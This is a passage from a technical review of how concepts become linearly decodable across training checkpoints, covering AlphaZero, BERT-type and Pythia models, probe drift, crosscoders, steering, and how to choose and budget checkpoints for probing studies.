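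The penalty can also affect when a concept seems to appear, as it did for material. Sparse probes could predict each side's material from the input, but they could predict the difference between the two sides only after training. An ordinary linear probe could have found the difference before training by subtracting one total from the other. The sparse probes probably failed because the two totals tend to fall together as a game goes on. Their difference therefore varies much less than either total, so predicting it reduces the squared error too little to outweigh the penalty on the weights. McGrath and colleagues infer that the trained network represents the difference compactly, which is a real change from the untrained network.

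They also argue that any change in a probe's score must come from the network, because they fitted every probe in the same way. But the network's activations may have changed only in scale, and a fixed penalty is less strict on larger activations. AlphaZero limits this effect by capping each activation at 15, but the penalties they tried for numerical concepts differed only by a factor of about three, so tuning could not have corrected for large changes in scale.

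Some concepts become decodable gradually across the blocks because AlphaZero's convolutions pass information only between neighbouring squares. The network therefore needs several blocks to compute whether a bishop can capture a piece on the far side of the board.

### Language models: early gains and slower ones

Two earlier studies followed language models similar to BERT through a million training steps each. Chiang, Huang and Lee (2020), in *Pretrained Language Model Embryology*, studied ALBERT, whose layers all share the same weights. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Probing Across Time*, trained their own 125-million-parameter RoBERTa and tested it at about 62 checkpoints. Both studies used linear probes for grammar, but they tested factual knowledge by having the model fill in a missing word.

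| Model | What the researchers tested | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT | Part of speech, type of phrase | Linear probe | Rises quickly in the first 10% of training, then stays level |
| ALBERT | Semantic roles | Linear probe | Peaks about 15% of the way through, then declines slightly |
| RoBERTa | Grammar | Linear probe | Reaches the 97% mark after 20% of training |
| RoBERTa | Grammar | Choosing the grammatical sentence of a pair | Reaches the 97% mark after 36% |
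| RoBERTa | Facts and common sense | Filling in words, comparing sentences | Most tests need more than half of training |
| RoBERTa | Reasoning | Choosing a missing word | Mostly not learned |

Liu and colleagues conclude that RoBERTa acquires linguistic knowledge quickly and facts more slowly. The order was the same whether they trained it on Wikipedia, news or stories, although the choice of text strongly affected the factual scores. However, they tested grammar with probes and facts with the model's own answers, so the results do not show when a linear probe could have decoded the facts.

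The 97% mark is also ambiguous. Liu and colleagues define it as 97% of the model's best score, but describe the grammar result as 97% of the improvement. If a probe scores 70 on the untrained model and 95 at its best, it reaches 97% of its best score at about 92, after only 89% of the improvement. Under the best-score definition, concepts that are easy to decode from random weights therefore reach the mark earlier. Liu and colleagues used only linear probes because, in some cases, probes with hidden layers scored almost as well on the untrained RoBERTa as on any later checkpoint, which would have obscured most of the learning.

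The timing also varied by layer. In ALBERT, the layers near the output began with lower part-of-speech scores than the layers near the input, then overtook them and later declined, even though all layers share the same weights. Someone who probed only one late layer would have recorded a loss of grammatical information, although part of the change was in which layers the information was easiest to decode from.

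Chiang and colleagues found that ALBERT's answers to some factual questions alternately improved and worsened during training, and suggested that the model forgets facts it has not seen recently. They concluded that knowledge does not generally improve with more training. Liu and colleagues found that RoBERTa did improve on other factual tests. They attributed the disagreement to the choice of questions, because Chiang and colleagues used part of a dataset on which RoBERTa's score also levelled off early.

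*Towards Tracing Trustworthiness Dynamics* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applied the approach to a much larger model and to concepts related to safety. The researchers probed all 32 layers of a 7-billion-parameter language model at 360 checkpoints, using 11,520 probes per concept. The probes read the last token of each text and predicted whether the text was truthful, toxic, aware of privacy, or free of stereotypes. A fifth set of probes, meant to measure robustness, detected whether the researchers had randomly changed the case of 5% of the letters.

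For all five concepts, accuracy rose early in training and then fluctuated, and it was highest in the middle layers. The result for changed letters is weak evidence of robustness, because a network can detect odd capitals without being able to ignore them. The concepts may have become decodable before the first saved checkpoint. Checkpoint 179 was about halfway through training, so if the checkpoints were evenly spaced, the first came after roughly 0.3% of training.

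Qian and colleagues also estimated mutual information during training and report a fitting phase followed by a compression phase. The theorem by Nikolaou and colleagues implies that the true mutual information is the same at every checkpoint, so the changes in the estimates more likely reflect changes in how the activations are arranged.

A further test took the difference between the mean activations for true and false statements at the halfway checkpoint and added it to the activations of a finished chat model built from the same network. On a test of truthfulness, the chat model's combined score for being truthful and informative rose from 0.37 to 0.68, compared with 0.66 when the direction came from the chat model itself. The direction found halfway through training could therefore still influence the finished model's answers, though adding it slightly reduced the model's general abilities.

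### Concept Energy

Probe scores show when a concept becomes easier to decode, but not whether the training objective is acting on it at that moment. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (November 2026) proposes a measure of the latter, called Concept Energy. The paper covers 12 concepts, including word frequency, parts of speech and types of named entity, at every layer of two Pythia models (410 million and 1 billion parameters) and at 19 checkpoints from step 1 to step 143,000.

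The calculation for one concept, layer and checkpoint has five steps:

1. Fit a linear probe and find the k independent directions that it uses. A regression uses one direction, and a classifier with C labels uses C − 1. Let the columns of U be perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span these directions.
2. At about 8,000 token positions, calculate the gradient g of the next-token loss with respect to the activation. The gradient shows which small changes to the activation would affect the loss most.
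3. Calculate the share of the gradients' squared length that lies in the probe's directions: π = Σ‖Uᵀg‖² / Σ‖g‖².
4. Compare this with the share expected for k random directions out of d: E = log₂(π / (k/d)).
5. Repeat the calculation with a probe fitted to a control task, and subtract: Concept Energy = E(real) − E(control).

For example, activations in Pythia-410M have 1,024 dimensions, and the part-of-speech probe uses 15 directions, so 15 random directions would receive about 1.5% of the total. If the real probe's directions receive 6% and the control probe's receive 3%, E is 2 for the real probe and 1 for the control. The Concept Energy is then 1, so the loss is twice as concentrated in the real probe's directions as in the control's. The measured values were smaller. From step 64 onwards, the median for part of speech in this model was 0.38, so the real directions received about 30%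 more than the control directions.

The paper tests whether this concentration comes before a concept becomes decodable. It measures decodability by selectivity, the real score minus the control score, and treats a concept as becoming decodable in the interval where selectivity rises fastest relative to the logarithm of the training step. Subtracting the control score made little difference to the dates, because control scores barely changed during training.

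The paper dates Concept Energy to its first clear peak. It then averages the dates over the layers, and treats two events as simultaneous if they are less than half a checkpoint interval apart. By this definition, energy came first for 11 of 12 concepts in the smaller model and 9 of 12 in the larger one. Other definitions give a different picture:

| Date of the energy event | Pythia-410M: energy first / tied / decodability first | Pythia-1B: energy first / tied / decodability first |
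|---|---|---|
| First clear peak | 11 / 1 / 0 | 9 / 2 / 1 |
| Highest value | 8 / 2 / 2 | 7 / 3 / 2 |
| Half of the total positive energy | 4 / 5 / 3 | 4 / 5 / 3 |

The first definition favours the paper's hypothesis because it uses the first peak in energy. About 45% of the energy curves have more than one peak, so this choice moves the energy event earlier, and nothing similar moves the date for decodability. Some of the early peaks may also be noise, because the rule for a clear peak depends on the height of each curve rather than on the size of random fluctuations. For one of the word-sequence statistics, energy in the larger model stayed close to zero throughout training, yet every layer had a peak that qualified.

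It is therefore uncertain whether energy generally comes first. The paper gives better evidence that the loss can keep acting on a concept after its probe score levels off. For word frequency, Concept Energy rose again late in training, after decodability had stopped improving. The paper warns that Concept Energy does not show whether the model uses a concept.

At the end of training, the probes decoded some concepts much better than others. The best R² for word frequency was 0.89 in both models. The best R² was only 0.16 in the smaller model and 0.18 in the larger one for a measure of how much the token two places back helps predict the current token, beyond what the token just before it contributes.

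These points in training are not directly comparable with those for RoBERTa, because a score that jumps early and then rises slowly has its steepest rise long before it reaches 97% of its best value. The models also process different amounts of text per step.

### Does decodability come before behaviour?

A concept can become decodable before, during or after the related change in a network's behaviour. The clearest case of decodability coming first is material, each side's piece count, in AlphaZero. A probe could read material from the board before any training, but it did not influence the untrained network's evaluation. To find out when that changed, McGrath and colleagues predicted AlphaZero's evaluation of positions from six of Stockfish's scores. Material began to matter at about step 16,000, and king safety, threats and mobility at about step 32,000.

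More complex concepts became decodable at about the same time as AlphaZero's play changed. Its first-move probabilities stayed almost uniform for 25,000 steps, then shifted to standard openings by about step 60,000. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion, compared games between checkpoints before he saw the probe results. He noticed the network had a crude grasp of material at step 16,000 and a solid one at step 32,000, and that its main improvement by step 64,000 was in king safety. The study gives many of its timings only as 16,000, 32,000 or 64,000 steps, which is too coarse to show whether decodability or behaviour changed first.

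*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* compares the timing of decodability and behaviour more precisely, for subject–verb agreement in Pythia-410M. In "the keys to the cabinet are", the verb must agree with "keys", not "cabinet". A probe predicted from the last token before the verb whether the verb would be singular or plural. The researchers measured behaviour by checking whether the model gave a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in pairs from a standard test. Decodability rose fastest near step 297 and Concept Energy peaked near step 357, which counts as a tie. Behaviour improved fastest between the checkpoints at steps 1,000 and 2,000, which the paper records as step 1,414.

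Part of this gap may come from a shortcut. In every sentence used for the probe, at least one noun between the subject and the verb had the opposite number to the subject. A probe that recognises "cabinet" as singular can therefore guess that the verb is plural without finding the subject. A baseline that saw only the last token was right 84.7% of the time. The probe reached 93% only after roughly 1,000 steps, close to when behaviour improved. The early rise may therefore show that the last word's number had become easier to read, while the later rise may show that the network had started to track the subject. Selectivity does not correct for this shortcut, because the control task measures only memorisation.

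The probe and the behavioural test also used different sentences. RoBERTa's choices between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences reached the 97% mark for subject–verb agreement about as early as the grammar probes did on average, or earlier. This is a reason not to generalise from the Pythia result, although it doesn't directly contradict it, because the grammar probes did not test agreement.

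Word frequency is an example of the opposite order. Early in training, a language model's predictions come to resemble overall word frequencies, and later they depend more on context. Pythia-1B's predictions were closest to those frequencies at step 128. In eight of the 14 layers with usable dates, the decodability of the current token's frequency rose fastest between steps 512 and 1,000, after the predictions had started to move away from word frequencies. In five other layers, it rose fastest between steps 32 and 64, before the predictions came closest. A study of a single layer could therefore have found either order.

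## Which checkpoints should be probed, and how should they be compared?

Probing the final checkpoint is enough to support a claim about the finished model. Showing that training made a concept easier to decode requires at least two checkpoints, step 0 and the last, and finding out when the change happened requires many more.

A base model's results seem to carry over better to its post-trained version when the probe reads the text being judged than when it reads the last token of the prompt, where the model gives its answer. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) compared base and post-trained models in six families, using judgements such as whether a human or an AI wrote a German text. Similarity was measured with linear CKA, which is 1 when two sets of activations are identical apart from rotation and scale. In the three families with checkpoints from each stage of post-training,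 activations at the tokens of the text scored 0.97 to 0.999, while the median at the answer position was only 0.65 to 0.85. CKA scores run high with 238 texts and about 4,000 dimensions, so the difference between the two positions is more informative than the values near 1.

### Spacing the checkpoints

Networks change fastest at the start of training. In *Subspace Chronicles*, Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues (2023) probed BERT-type models for nine concepts over two million training steps, and most scores rose steeply between steps 1,000 and 10,000. The earliest trained checkpoint available was from step 20,000, after most of this learning had happened, so they had to retrain the models from the same starting weights and save 29 checkpoints from the early steps.

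It is better to double the step number from one checkpoint to the next than to space checkpoints evenly, because a change can then be dated to within a factor of two whether it happens at step 100 or step 100,000. Twenty evenly spaced checkpoints from a Pythia run of 143,000 steps would be about 7,000 steps apart, and the first one after step 0 would come after many concepts had become decodable. Pythia's saved checkpoints allow a series of 20 with roughly doubled steps: step 0, the ten powers of two from 1 to 512, eight more doubling from 1,000 to 128,000, and the final step, 143,000.

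Spacing checkpoints by doubling leaves very few in the second half of training, so it could miss a late decline. In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) compromised by using 32 of Pythia's 154 checkpoints, with all 20 from before step 10,000 and 12 spread over the rest of training.

Extra checkpoints should come from periods of training when the loss or the model's behaviour changes suddenly. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) looked for jumps in grammatical accuracy and drops in the similarity of middle-layer activations between checkpoints. In Pythia-1B, accuracy on subject–verb agreement rose from near 50% to above 90% between 128 million and 4 billion training tokens (roughly steps 64 to 2,000).

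The extra checkpoints should start well before the model's behaviour improves sharply. In *Learning to Read Out*, a probe on Pythia-6.9B's final activations could almost perfectly predict whether a verb should be singular or plural by step 512, when the model's own choice between the two forms was still at chance. Checkpoints clustered around the improvement in the model's answers would have missed the rise in probe accuracy.

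Every checkpoint should get the same labelled examples, as in the AlphaZero study, split into the same training, validation and test sets. As with layers, sharing the test set allows a paired comparison of two checkpoints, which is more precise than an unpaired one. When the series extends into post-training, the prompt's wording also has to stay fixed. Laubrock gave each base model and its post-trained version the same plain prompt, without the chat format, so that only the network differed.

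Step 0 provides the untrained baseline, which can be high. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues' probes reached F1 scores above 60% on part of speech and coreference when the model's weights were still random.

The best layer can also change during training. In the same study, the layers that the probes relied on were in the lower half of the network between steps 100 and 1,000, then moved upwards until about step 10,000. Topic later settled in lower layers and sentiment in higher ones. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* found that the gap between the best layer and the last layer in Pythia-1.4B widened at every checkpoint, reaching 0.317. A layer chosen on the finished model may therefore give a misleading picture of earlier training, so it's worth probing every layer at a few checkpoints before choosing one.

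### Refitting a probe or carrying it forward

With a series of checkpoints, a researcher can refit the probe at each one or fit it once and apply it unchanged to later checkpoints. Refitting tests whether the concept is linearly decodable at each checkpoint, while reusing the probe tests whether the concept is still encoded in the same direction.

A network with two numbers per activation shows the difference. Suppose positive examples are centred on (1, 0) and negative ones on (−1, 0), with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 1 in each dimension. The best probe reads only the first number. Further training then rotates all the activations around the origin:

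| Rotation | AUROC of the old probe | AUROC of a refitted probe |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 20° | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| 45° | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| 80° | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 90° | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| 180° | 0.08 | 0.92 |

The concept is equally decodable at every angle. At 90° the classes differ only in the second number, which the old probe doesn't use, and at 180° the old probe ranks nearly every pair in the wrong order. CKA would be 1 in every row because rotation doesn't affect it, so a high CKA does not guarantee that an old probe still works.

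Activations can also shift without rotating. If training adds 3 to the first number of every activation, the old probe classifies almost everything as positive and its accuracy falls to about 50%, but its AUROC stays at 0.92. Reporting both accuracy and AUROC helps show whether the best threshold or the best direction has changed.

Müller-Eberstein and colleagues measured such movement by the angle between the subspaces that their probes used at successive checkpoints. The angle was about 45° during the steep learning phase and 5° to 20° by the end of training, even though the later checkpoints were spaced much further apart. Small turns still accumulate. If each turn is at right angles to the earlier ones, the cosines multiply, so ten turns of 15° produce a total turn of about 45°.

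Those angles probably overstate how far the concept moved within a layer. Each probe read a weighted mixture of all the layers, so its subspace could rotate because the layer weights changed. Probes fitted to different samples at the same checkpoint would also differ somewhat, and the angle between them is the right baseline for drift. Scoring the earlier checkpoint's probe on the later checkpoint's activations is a more direct test, since several directions may decode a concept about equally well.

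Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, ran that test on small models and found that probes carried over from an earlier checkpoint fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps. Dingeto then ran the same inputs through the old and new checkpoints and fitted an affine map, h_old ≈ A·h_new + c, which needs no labels. Applying the old probe to the mapped activations restored its performance in all nine cases. A rotation alone recovered only about half of the lost performance, so training had also stretched or sheared the activations. An affine map followed by a linear probe is itself a linear probe, so the restored performance shows that the concepts were still linearly decodable at the new checkpoint.

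Probes reused on later checkpoints don't always fail so quickly. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) fitted a probe at step 400,000 of a model's training, long after the early period of rapid change, and the probe still had an AUROC of 0.74 at step 2,627,000. It predicted whether the model would answer benchmark questions correctly, not whether a concept was present in the text. The number of steps since fitting is therefore a poor guide to whether a probe still works.

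Comparing the carried probe with the refitted probe shows how much of a decline comes from drift. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* followed a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model while reinforcement learning trained it to write code. The carried probe's accuracy fell from 0.864 to 0.714, and the refitted probe's fell from 0.864 to 0.792. So about half of the carried probe's drop in accuracy was a real fall in decodability, and the rest was drift. Anyone who monitors a model during training with a fixed detector needs to recheck it against fresh labels or realign it, because either cause can lower the detection rate.

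### Following features with crosscoders

Probes follow concepts that the researcher has chosen. A crosscoder looks for features, meaning directions that are active on only some inputs, and matches them across checkpoints without labels. It is a sparse autoencoder that reads the activations h_t from several checkpoints t at once:

f = σ(Σ_t E_t h_t + b)

ĥ_t = D_t f + b_t

Here f is a long list of feature strengths, σ sets most of them to zero, and E_t and D_t are weight matrices for checkpoint t. Training minimises the error between h_t and its reconstruction ĥ_t, plus a penalty for using many features. All checkpoints share f, but each has its own D_t, so a feature can keep its identity while its direction, a column of D_t, changes between checkpoints. If the feature contributes nothing at some checkpoint, the penalty shrinks that column towards zero, so the column's length tracks how strongly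 the feature is present.

Ge and colleagues trained crosscoders on 32 checkpoints of two Pythia models. Most features either existed at random initialisation and gradually faded, or began to form around step 1,000. Each feature's direction before step 1,000 was nearly at right angles to its direction afterwards, and it turned slowly from then on. A probe fitted at step 500 would therefore be almost useless at step 2,000, even for a feature that existed at both. Ge and colleagues also trained linear probes to detect when each feature was active. Probe error fell as the feature's decoder column grew longer, with an average correlation of −0.87, so column length is a reasonable proxy for how well a linear probe can detect the feature.

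More complex features reportedly peak later, but the evidence is modest. Across 100 features, the correlation between peak time and complexity, as rated by a language model, was 0.31.

Bayazit and colleagues added a causal measure. For each feature and checkpoint, they estimated how much setting the feature to zero would weaken the model's preference for the grammatical verb, then compared these effects across checkpoints. Pythia-1B was about equally accurate at 4 billion and 286 billion tokens, yet many features mattered at only one of the two. Early features often detected particular word fragments, such as "-ans", and later ones detected broader classes such as prepositions. A network can therefore change how it does a task while its accuracy stays level, and this could also happen while probe accuracy stays level.

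These histories depend on which checkpoints are included. *Learning to Read Out* fitted a crosscoder to Pythia-1B's output weights instead of its activations, and 24% of features appeared early and then decayed. Without the checkpoints before step 256, that share fell to 0.02%. Bayazit and colleagues also acknowledge that their conclusions depend on the checkpoints they selected.

Crosscoders also take a lot of compute. Bayazit and colleagues estimate 12 hours on one high-end GPU for three checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter model. Crosscoders are useful for finding out what changed between a few checkpoints. Refitted probes are a more direct way to find when a concept that already has labels appears during training, and they take less compute.

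### Is the last checkpoint the best?

For language models in pretraining, the last checkpoint is usually the best or close to it, although ALBERT's scores for semantic roles peaked early and then fell slightly. Declines are clearest in self-supervised image models. During the long training of Meta's DINOv3 (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025), classification of whole images kept improving while the patch activations became worse for segmentation. To counter this, the developers used Gram anchoring, which pulls the similarities between patches back towards those in an earlier checkpoint. *Exploring Structural Degradation in Dense Representations for Self-supervised Learning* (2025) reports similar declines in 16 training methods. The last checkpoint may therefore be the best for probing whether a photograph contains a dog, while a much earlier one is best for probing whether a patch is part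 of the dog.

Supervised classifiers may lose concepts through neural collapse, which progresses as training continues after the network stops making errors on its training images. Probing several late checkpoints for a concept that varies within a class would test this.

Fine-tuning can lower decodability too, as it did in the Olmo model. Laubrock found that refitted probes at the answer position scored lower after post-training in four of six model families. But probes for whether a statement was true, including negated statements, stayed at or near ceiling in every model. The effect therefore depends on the concept and on where the probe reads.

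The training loss does not reliably reveal such a decline. Dingeto added an objective that pulled a model's activations towards their own reconstructions, and even newly fitted probes were less accurate, although the model predicted text as well as before. This shows that the information was no longer linearly decodable. Dingeto also concludes that it was gone, which the probes do not establish.

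### Choosing a checkpoint without labels

Several measures try to rank checkpoints from their activations alone. The best known is RankMe, which Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues proposed in 2022 for self-supervised image models. Take the activations for many images, compute the singular values σ_k of that table, which measure how far the activations extend in each direction, and let p_k be σ_k divided by their sum. Then

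RankMe = exp(−Σ_k p_k log p_k)

Four equally used directions give a RankMe of 4. If one direction has 97% of the total and the other three have 1% each, RankMe is about 1.2. A low value indicates that the activations have collapsed into a few directions, which leaves little information for a linear probe to use.

Garrido and colleagues used RankMe to choose training settings, with almost no loss in final performance compared with choosing by labels. Choosing a checkpoint within one run is a different task. A high RankMe value also doesn't guarantee quality, since pure noise spreads over many directions too. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) found that effective rank in language models falls, rises, and then falls again during a compression phase. Performance on downstream tasks improved during that last phase, so picking the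 checkpoint with the highest rank would have missed those later gains. In language models, the huge activation of the first token can also dominate the singular values, so that token should be left out.

No single ranking of checkpoints can be right for two tasks that peak at different checkpoints, as whole-image classification and segmentation did in the DINOv3 run. Measures designed for one kind of task can do better. *Exploring Structural Degradation* proposes one for patch-level tasks and reports that using it to choose checkpoints raised segmentation scores by 3 points on average.

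Validation score is a better criterion than label-free measures for choosing a checkpoint in a probing study, because the study already has labels. Label-free measures are more useful for finding the periods when the network is changing, which is how Bayazit and colleagues used activation similarity. Picking the highest-scoring checkpoint inflates its score, just as picking the best layer does, so it needs to be evaluated on a fresh test set.

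### Variation between training runs

Refitting a probe with several seeds shows how much the probe varies, but not how much the network would vary if it were trained again. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues compared five runs of the same model with different starting weights. At the same training step, the probes' subspaces in different runs were more than 80° apart, close to the 90° expected of unrelated directions. In two runs with the same starting weights but slightly different data, the subspaces were about 60° apart. Yet the depth at which the probes found each concept varied little between runs.

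Konz, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) saw similar stability in image classifiers in *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data*. Probe accuracy varied across layers in much the same way in five separately trained ResNet-18 networks. Removing the 10,000 training images that seemed most important for a concept and then retraining did not change the probes' accuracy at the layer tested. The evidence is stronger for the snake concept, which had 170 validation images, than for a texture concept, which had 20.

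The pattern of probe accuracy across layers may carry over to a new training run, but probe directions should not be expected to. To support a claim about how an architecture learns, the researcher should measure when the concept becomes decodable in each run separately and report the range. If there is only one run, as for most large models, the timing should be reported as a result about that run only.

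### A worked budget

Take a network with 32 layers and 20 saved checkpoints. Fitting three seeds of a real task and a control task in every cell requires

32 × 20 × 3 × 2 = 3,840 probes

With 10,000 examples, 4,096 numbers per activation and two bytes per number, each cell takes up about 82 MB, and all 640 cells take up 52 GB. The seeds share the stored activations, but each should have its own sample of training examples and its own random control labels. Probing three separate training runs of the network would triple the number of probes to 11,520 and the storage to 157 GB.

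Starting with a coarse grid reduces this considerably. The researcher first probes every fourth layer at seven checkpoints, including step 0 and the last, with one seed. That is 8 × 7 × 2 = 112 probes. If the score rises between the seventh and tenth checkpoints and is highest near layer 12, the second grid covers layers 9 to 15 at the sixth to eleventh checkpoints with all three seeds, which adds 7 × 6 × 3 × 2 = 252 probes. The two grids total 364 probes, less than a tenth of the number in the full grid, and take about 8 GB.

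Dropping checkpoints saves more than dropping layers, because one pass over the examples yields the activations of every layer. A network of this size has around 7 billion weights, or 14 GB per checkpoint, so all 20 checkpoints take up 280 GB, far more than the activations. The two grids together need only 11 checkpoints.

The coarse grid can miss a concept that becomes decodable and fades again between two sampled checkpoints, or one that peaks in a few neighbouring layers. If the first scores are flat, a full layer sweep at one early, one middle and one late checkpoint is a safeguard that takes little compute, with 96 cells and 192 probes for one seed.

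## What do a high score and a low score leave unproved?

A high held-out score shows that a linear probe can predict the labels from the activations at one location. The network may not use the concept, or may have computed it many layers earlier, and the labels may track something other than the concept. A low score does not prove that the concept is absent, because a linear probe can fail to detect it.

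### Does the network use the concept?

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2021) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using data in which properties such as verb tense could not help. Probes still decoded these properties above chance. Much of the information came from the pretrained word embeddings that the networks started with. In synthetic tasks, probes decoded a property well above chance even when it occurred in the training data only as random noise.

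Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021) tested directly whether BERT uses the information that probes decode in *Amnesic Probing*. They fitted a linear probe to BERT's activations, removed the directions it used, fitted a new probe to what remained, and repeated this until linear probes did no better than guessing the most common label. They then measured how well BERT predicted words from the remaining activations. Removing part-of-speech information made its predictions much worse. Removing phrase boundaries made almost no difference, although probes had decoded them well. Across the concepts tested, probe accuracy was a poor guide to how much BERT's predictions depended on the concept.

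For concepts with dozens of labels, this procedure removed hundreds of BERT's 768 dimensions. Removing that many random directions also did severe damage, so Elazar and colleagues compared each result with random removal. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) later proved in *LEACE* that no linear probe can beat a constant guess once every class has the same mean activation. Their formula equalizes the means with the smallest average change to the activations, and for a yes-or-no concept it changes them along only one direction.

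Removing even a single direction can affect more than the target concept. If the direction for toxicity has a cosine of 0.6 with the direction for informal style, removing the first takes away 36% of the squared length of the second. The output may then change because the network relied on style. Probing for style before and after the removal would reveal this loss.

If the output stays the same, the network may still use the concept. These methods remove only what a linear probe can read at one location, so later layers may recover the concept from a nonlinear copy or from another token.

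### Pushing activations along a direction

Researchers can also use steering, which means adding a concept's direction to the activations and checking whether the network's behaviour changes. Nolting and colleagues steered the activations for gorilla photographs towards the opposite sex, then checked which other gorilla was the network's closest match. At a moderate strength, 24% of the photographs switched from a match of the same sex to one of the opposite sex. Random directions of the same length caused fewer than 4% to switch.

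Strong steering can produce activations unlike any the network normally computes. To detect this, Nolting and colleagues measured how far each ordinary photograph's final vector lay from its nearest neighbour. They counted a steered photograph as degraded if its distance exceeded the 99th percentile of these distances. Fewer than 1% were degraded at the moderate strength, but nearly all were at the highest strengths. They checked only the final vector, so activations between the steered layer and that vector could still have been abnormal.

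Probes decoded age almost as well as sex (a best AUROC of 0.89 against 0.91), but steering along the age direction had a substantial effect only once many photographs were degraded. The evidence that the network uses age is therefore much weaker than for sex.

Swapping in a value from a real input is a gentler intervention. If h is the activation to change, h′ comes from another input and u is a direction of length 1, the new activation is

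h + (h′·u − h·u)u

The component along u then has a value that a real input produced, but that value and the rest of h may never otherwise occur together in the network.

### Separate parts for the probe and the output

*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, from August 2026, looks inside the network for the parts that drive a probe. The researchers approximated the feedforward networks of Gemma-2-2B with a transcoder, which writes their outputs as sums of sparse features. For each prompt, they traced which features contributed to the probe's score and which contributed to the model's next token. Many features appeared in only one of the two sets. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* reports what happened when the researchers switched them off:

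| Features switched off | Toxicity score | Next token changed | Truthfulness score | Next token changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 102.5 | 0% | 41.9 | 0% |
| Those behind the probe only | 41.3 | 0% | 29.8 | 25% |
| Those behind the next token only | 101.8 | 100% | 41.8 | 100% |
| Those behind both | 36.5 | 38% | 2.9 | 67% |

For toxicity, about 190 features per prompt affected the probe but not the next token. The separation was less clear for truthfulness, where the features that mattered most to the probe also affected the next token.

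The method partly produces this pattern, because the researchers chose each set of features for its effect on one outcome and excluded features that affected the other. The test also covers only the next token, so features that the toxicity probe relies on could still influence a later word or a decision to refuse a request. The results show that a probe can depend on parts of the network that the immediate output does not need, but the network may still use those parts for other outputs.

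### Does the concept form at the best layer?

A late layer may score well only because the residual stream has carried the concept forward. Since the stream is a running sum, a researcher can trace where the signal came from by splitting the probe's score exactly (leaving out the offset b):

w·h_L = w·h₀ + Σ (w·a_ℓ + w·f_ℓ)

Here h₀ is the token's initial vector, a_ℓ and f_ℓ are what attention and the feedforward network add at layer ℓ, and the sum runs from layer 1 to layer L. Each module's contribution to the difference between the classes is the average of its term over the positive examples minus the average over the negative ones.

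Suppose the total difference at layer 20 is 10, of which layer 5's feedforward network contributes 7 and layer 20 contributes 0.5. Layer 20 may still have the best probe, for example because the layers in between cancelled noise that overlapped with the concept. Splitting the difference by module shows which module wrote the signal to this token's stream, but not where the signal was first computed. Attention at layer 12, for example, may have copied it from another token, where layer 3 had computed it. Researchers can test for such a route by switching off the earlier module and checking whether the later score falls.

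For toxicity, *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* chose layer 22 for its steep rise in score rather than for the highest accuracy. Yet two of the features that best predicted the toxicity probe's score came from the first layer. One responded to insults about a person's intelligence and the other to expletives and slurs. Each appeared in about half the prompts, and its presence shifted the predicted score by more than 17 points. So even the layer with the steepest rise may mostly amplify a signal that the first layer had already detected in individual words.

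### Is the best layer to read also the best layer to change?

Researchers often choose which layers to steer based on how well a direction classifies examples. *In-Distribution Steering* (2025), for instance, intervenes only at layers where the direction has an F1 score above 0.7 on the examples used to compute that direction.

Changing the layer where a probe scores best may not change the model's answers. *Psychological Concept Neurons* (Harada and Hamada, 2026) probed language models for which of five personality traits a questionnaire statement describes. Probes could decode the traits from about a fifth of the way through the models to the end. In Llama 3 8B, the best probe was at layer 16. Setting that layer's most trait-selective feedforward units to extreme values moved the probe's prediction to the intended trait, more than 80% of the time for some traits. But with only this layer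 changed, the model almost never gave the intended answer when asked to name the trait. Changing units throughout the model raised the success rate to about 50% for the most responsive trait.

The effect on the probe is unsurprising, since the altered units feed directly into the residual stream. It is more informative that the model's answer did not change, but layer 16 was the only layer that Harada and Hamada report changing on its own. They therefore show that changing the best probing layer was not enough to change the answer, but they don't show that another single layer would have worked better. The choice of layer 16 was also uncertain, because many consecutive layers had similar accuracy and, with only 60 statements, each statement changes accuracy by 1.7 points.

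Other studies measured both curves. These are the best layers they found:

| Model and concept | Best for probing | Best for steering |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni, emotion | 27 | 20 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal, emotion | 25 | 15 |
| MiniCPM-o, emotion | 10 | 19 |
| Whisper, speaker's gender | 9 | 23 |
| HuBERT, speaker's age | 13 | 12 |

The first three rows come from *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (Wang, Dang and colleagues, 2026), which studied models that accept text, audio and images. It reports that steering Qwen at four middle layers was about 26 times as effective as steering it at only its best probing layer. When single layers were compared, the effect at layer 18 was about seven times that at layer 27, with a confidence interval that just included zero.

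The gap between Qwen's best layers for probing and steering also depends on a probe curve that is flat near its peak. The probes reached 95% of their peak by layer 20, the best layer for steering, so choosing the earliest layer close to the peak would have picked the right layer to steer. Wang and colleagues describe the best steering depth as stable across architectures, but they tested only three models, and a four-layer intervention in MiniCPM-o had no clear effect.

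The last two rows come from *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026), a study of speech models. The rank correlation across layers between probe accuracy and the benefit of steering was 0.004 in Whisper and 0.64 in HuBERT. Probe accuracy can therefore help narrow down which layers to steer in some models but be useless for this in others.

*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* compares two concepts in the same model, LLaMA-3.1-8B. The probing columns give AUROC. The steering columns give the change in the model's preference for a true answer over a false one, or for positive over negative words, so their sizes are comparable only within a column:

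| Layer | Truthfulness, probing | Truthfulness, steering | Sentiment, probing | Sentiment, steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.946 | 0.455 | 0.971 | 0.300 |
| 14 | 0.960 | 0.333 | 0.980 | 0.849 |
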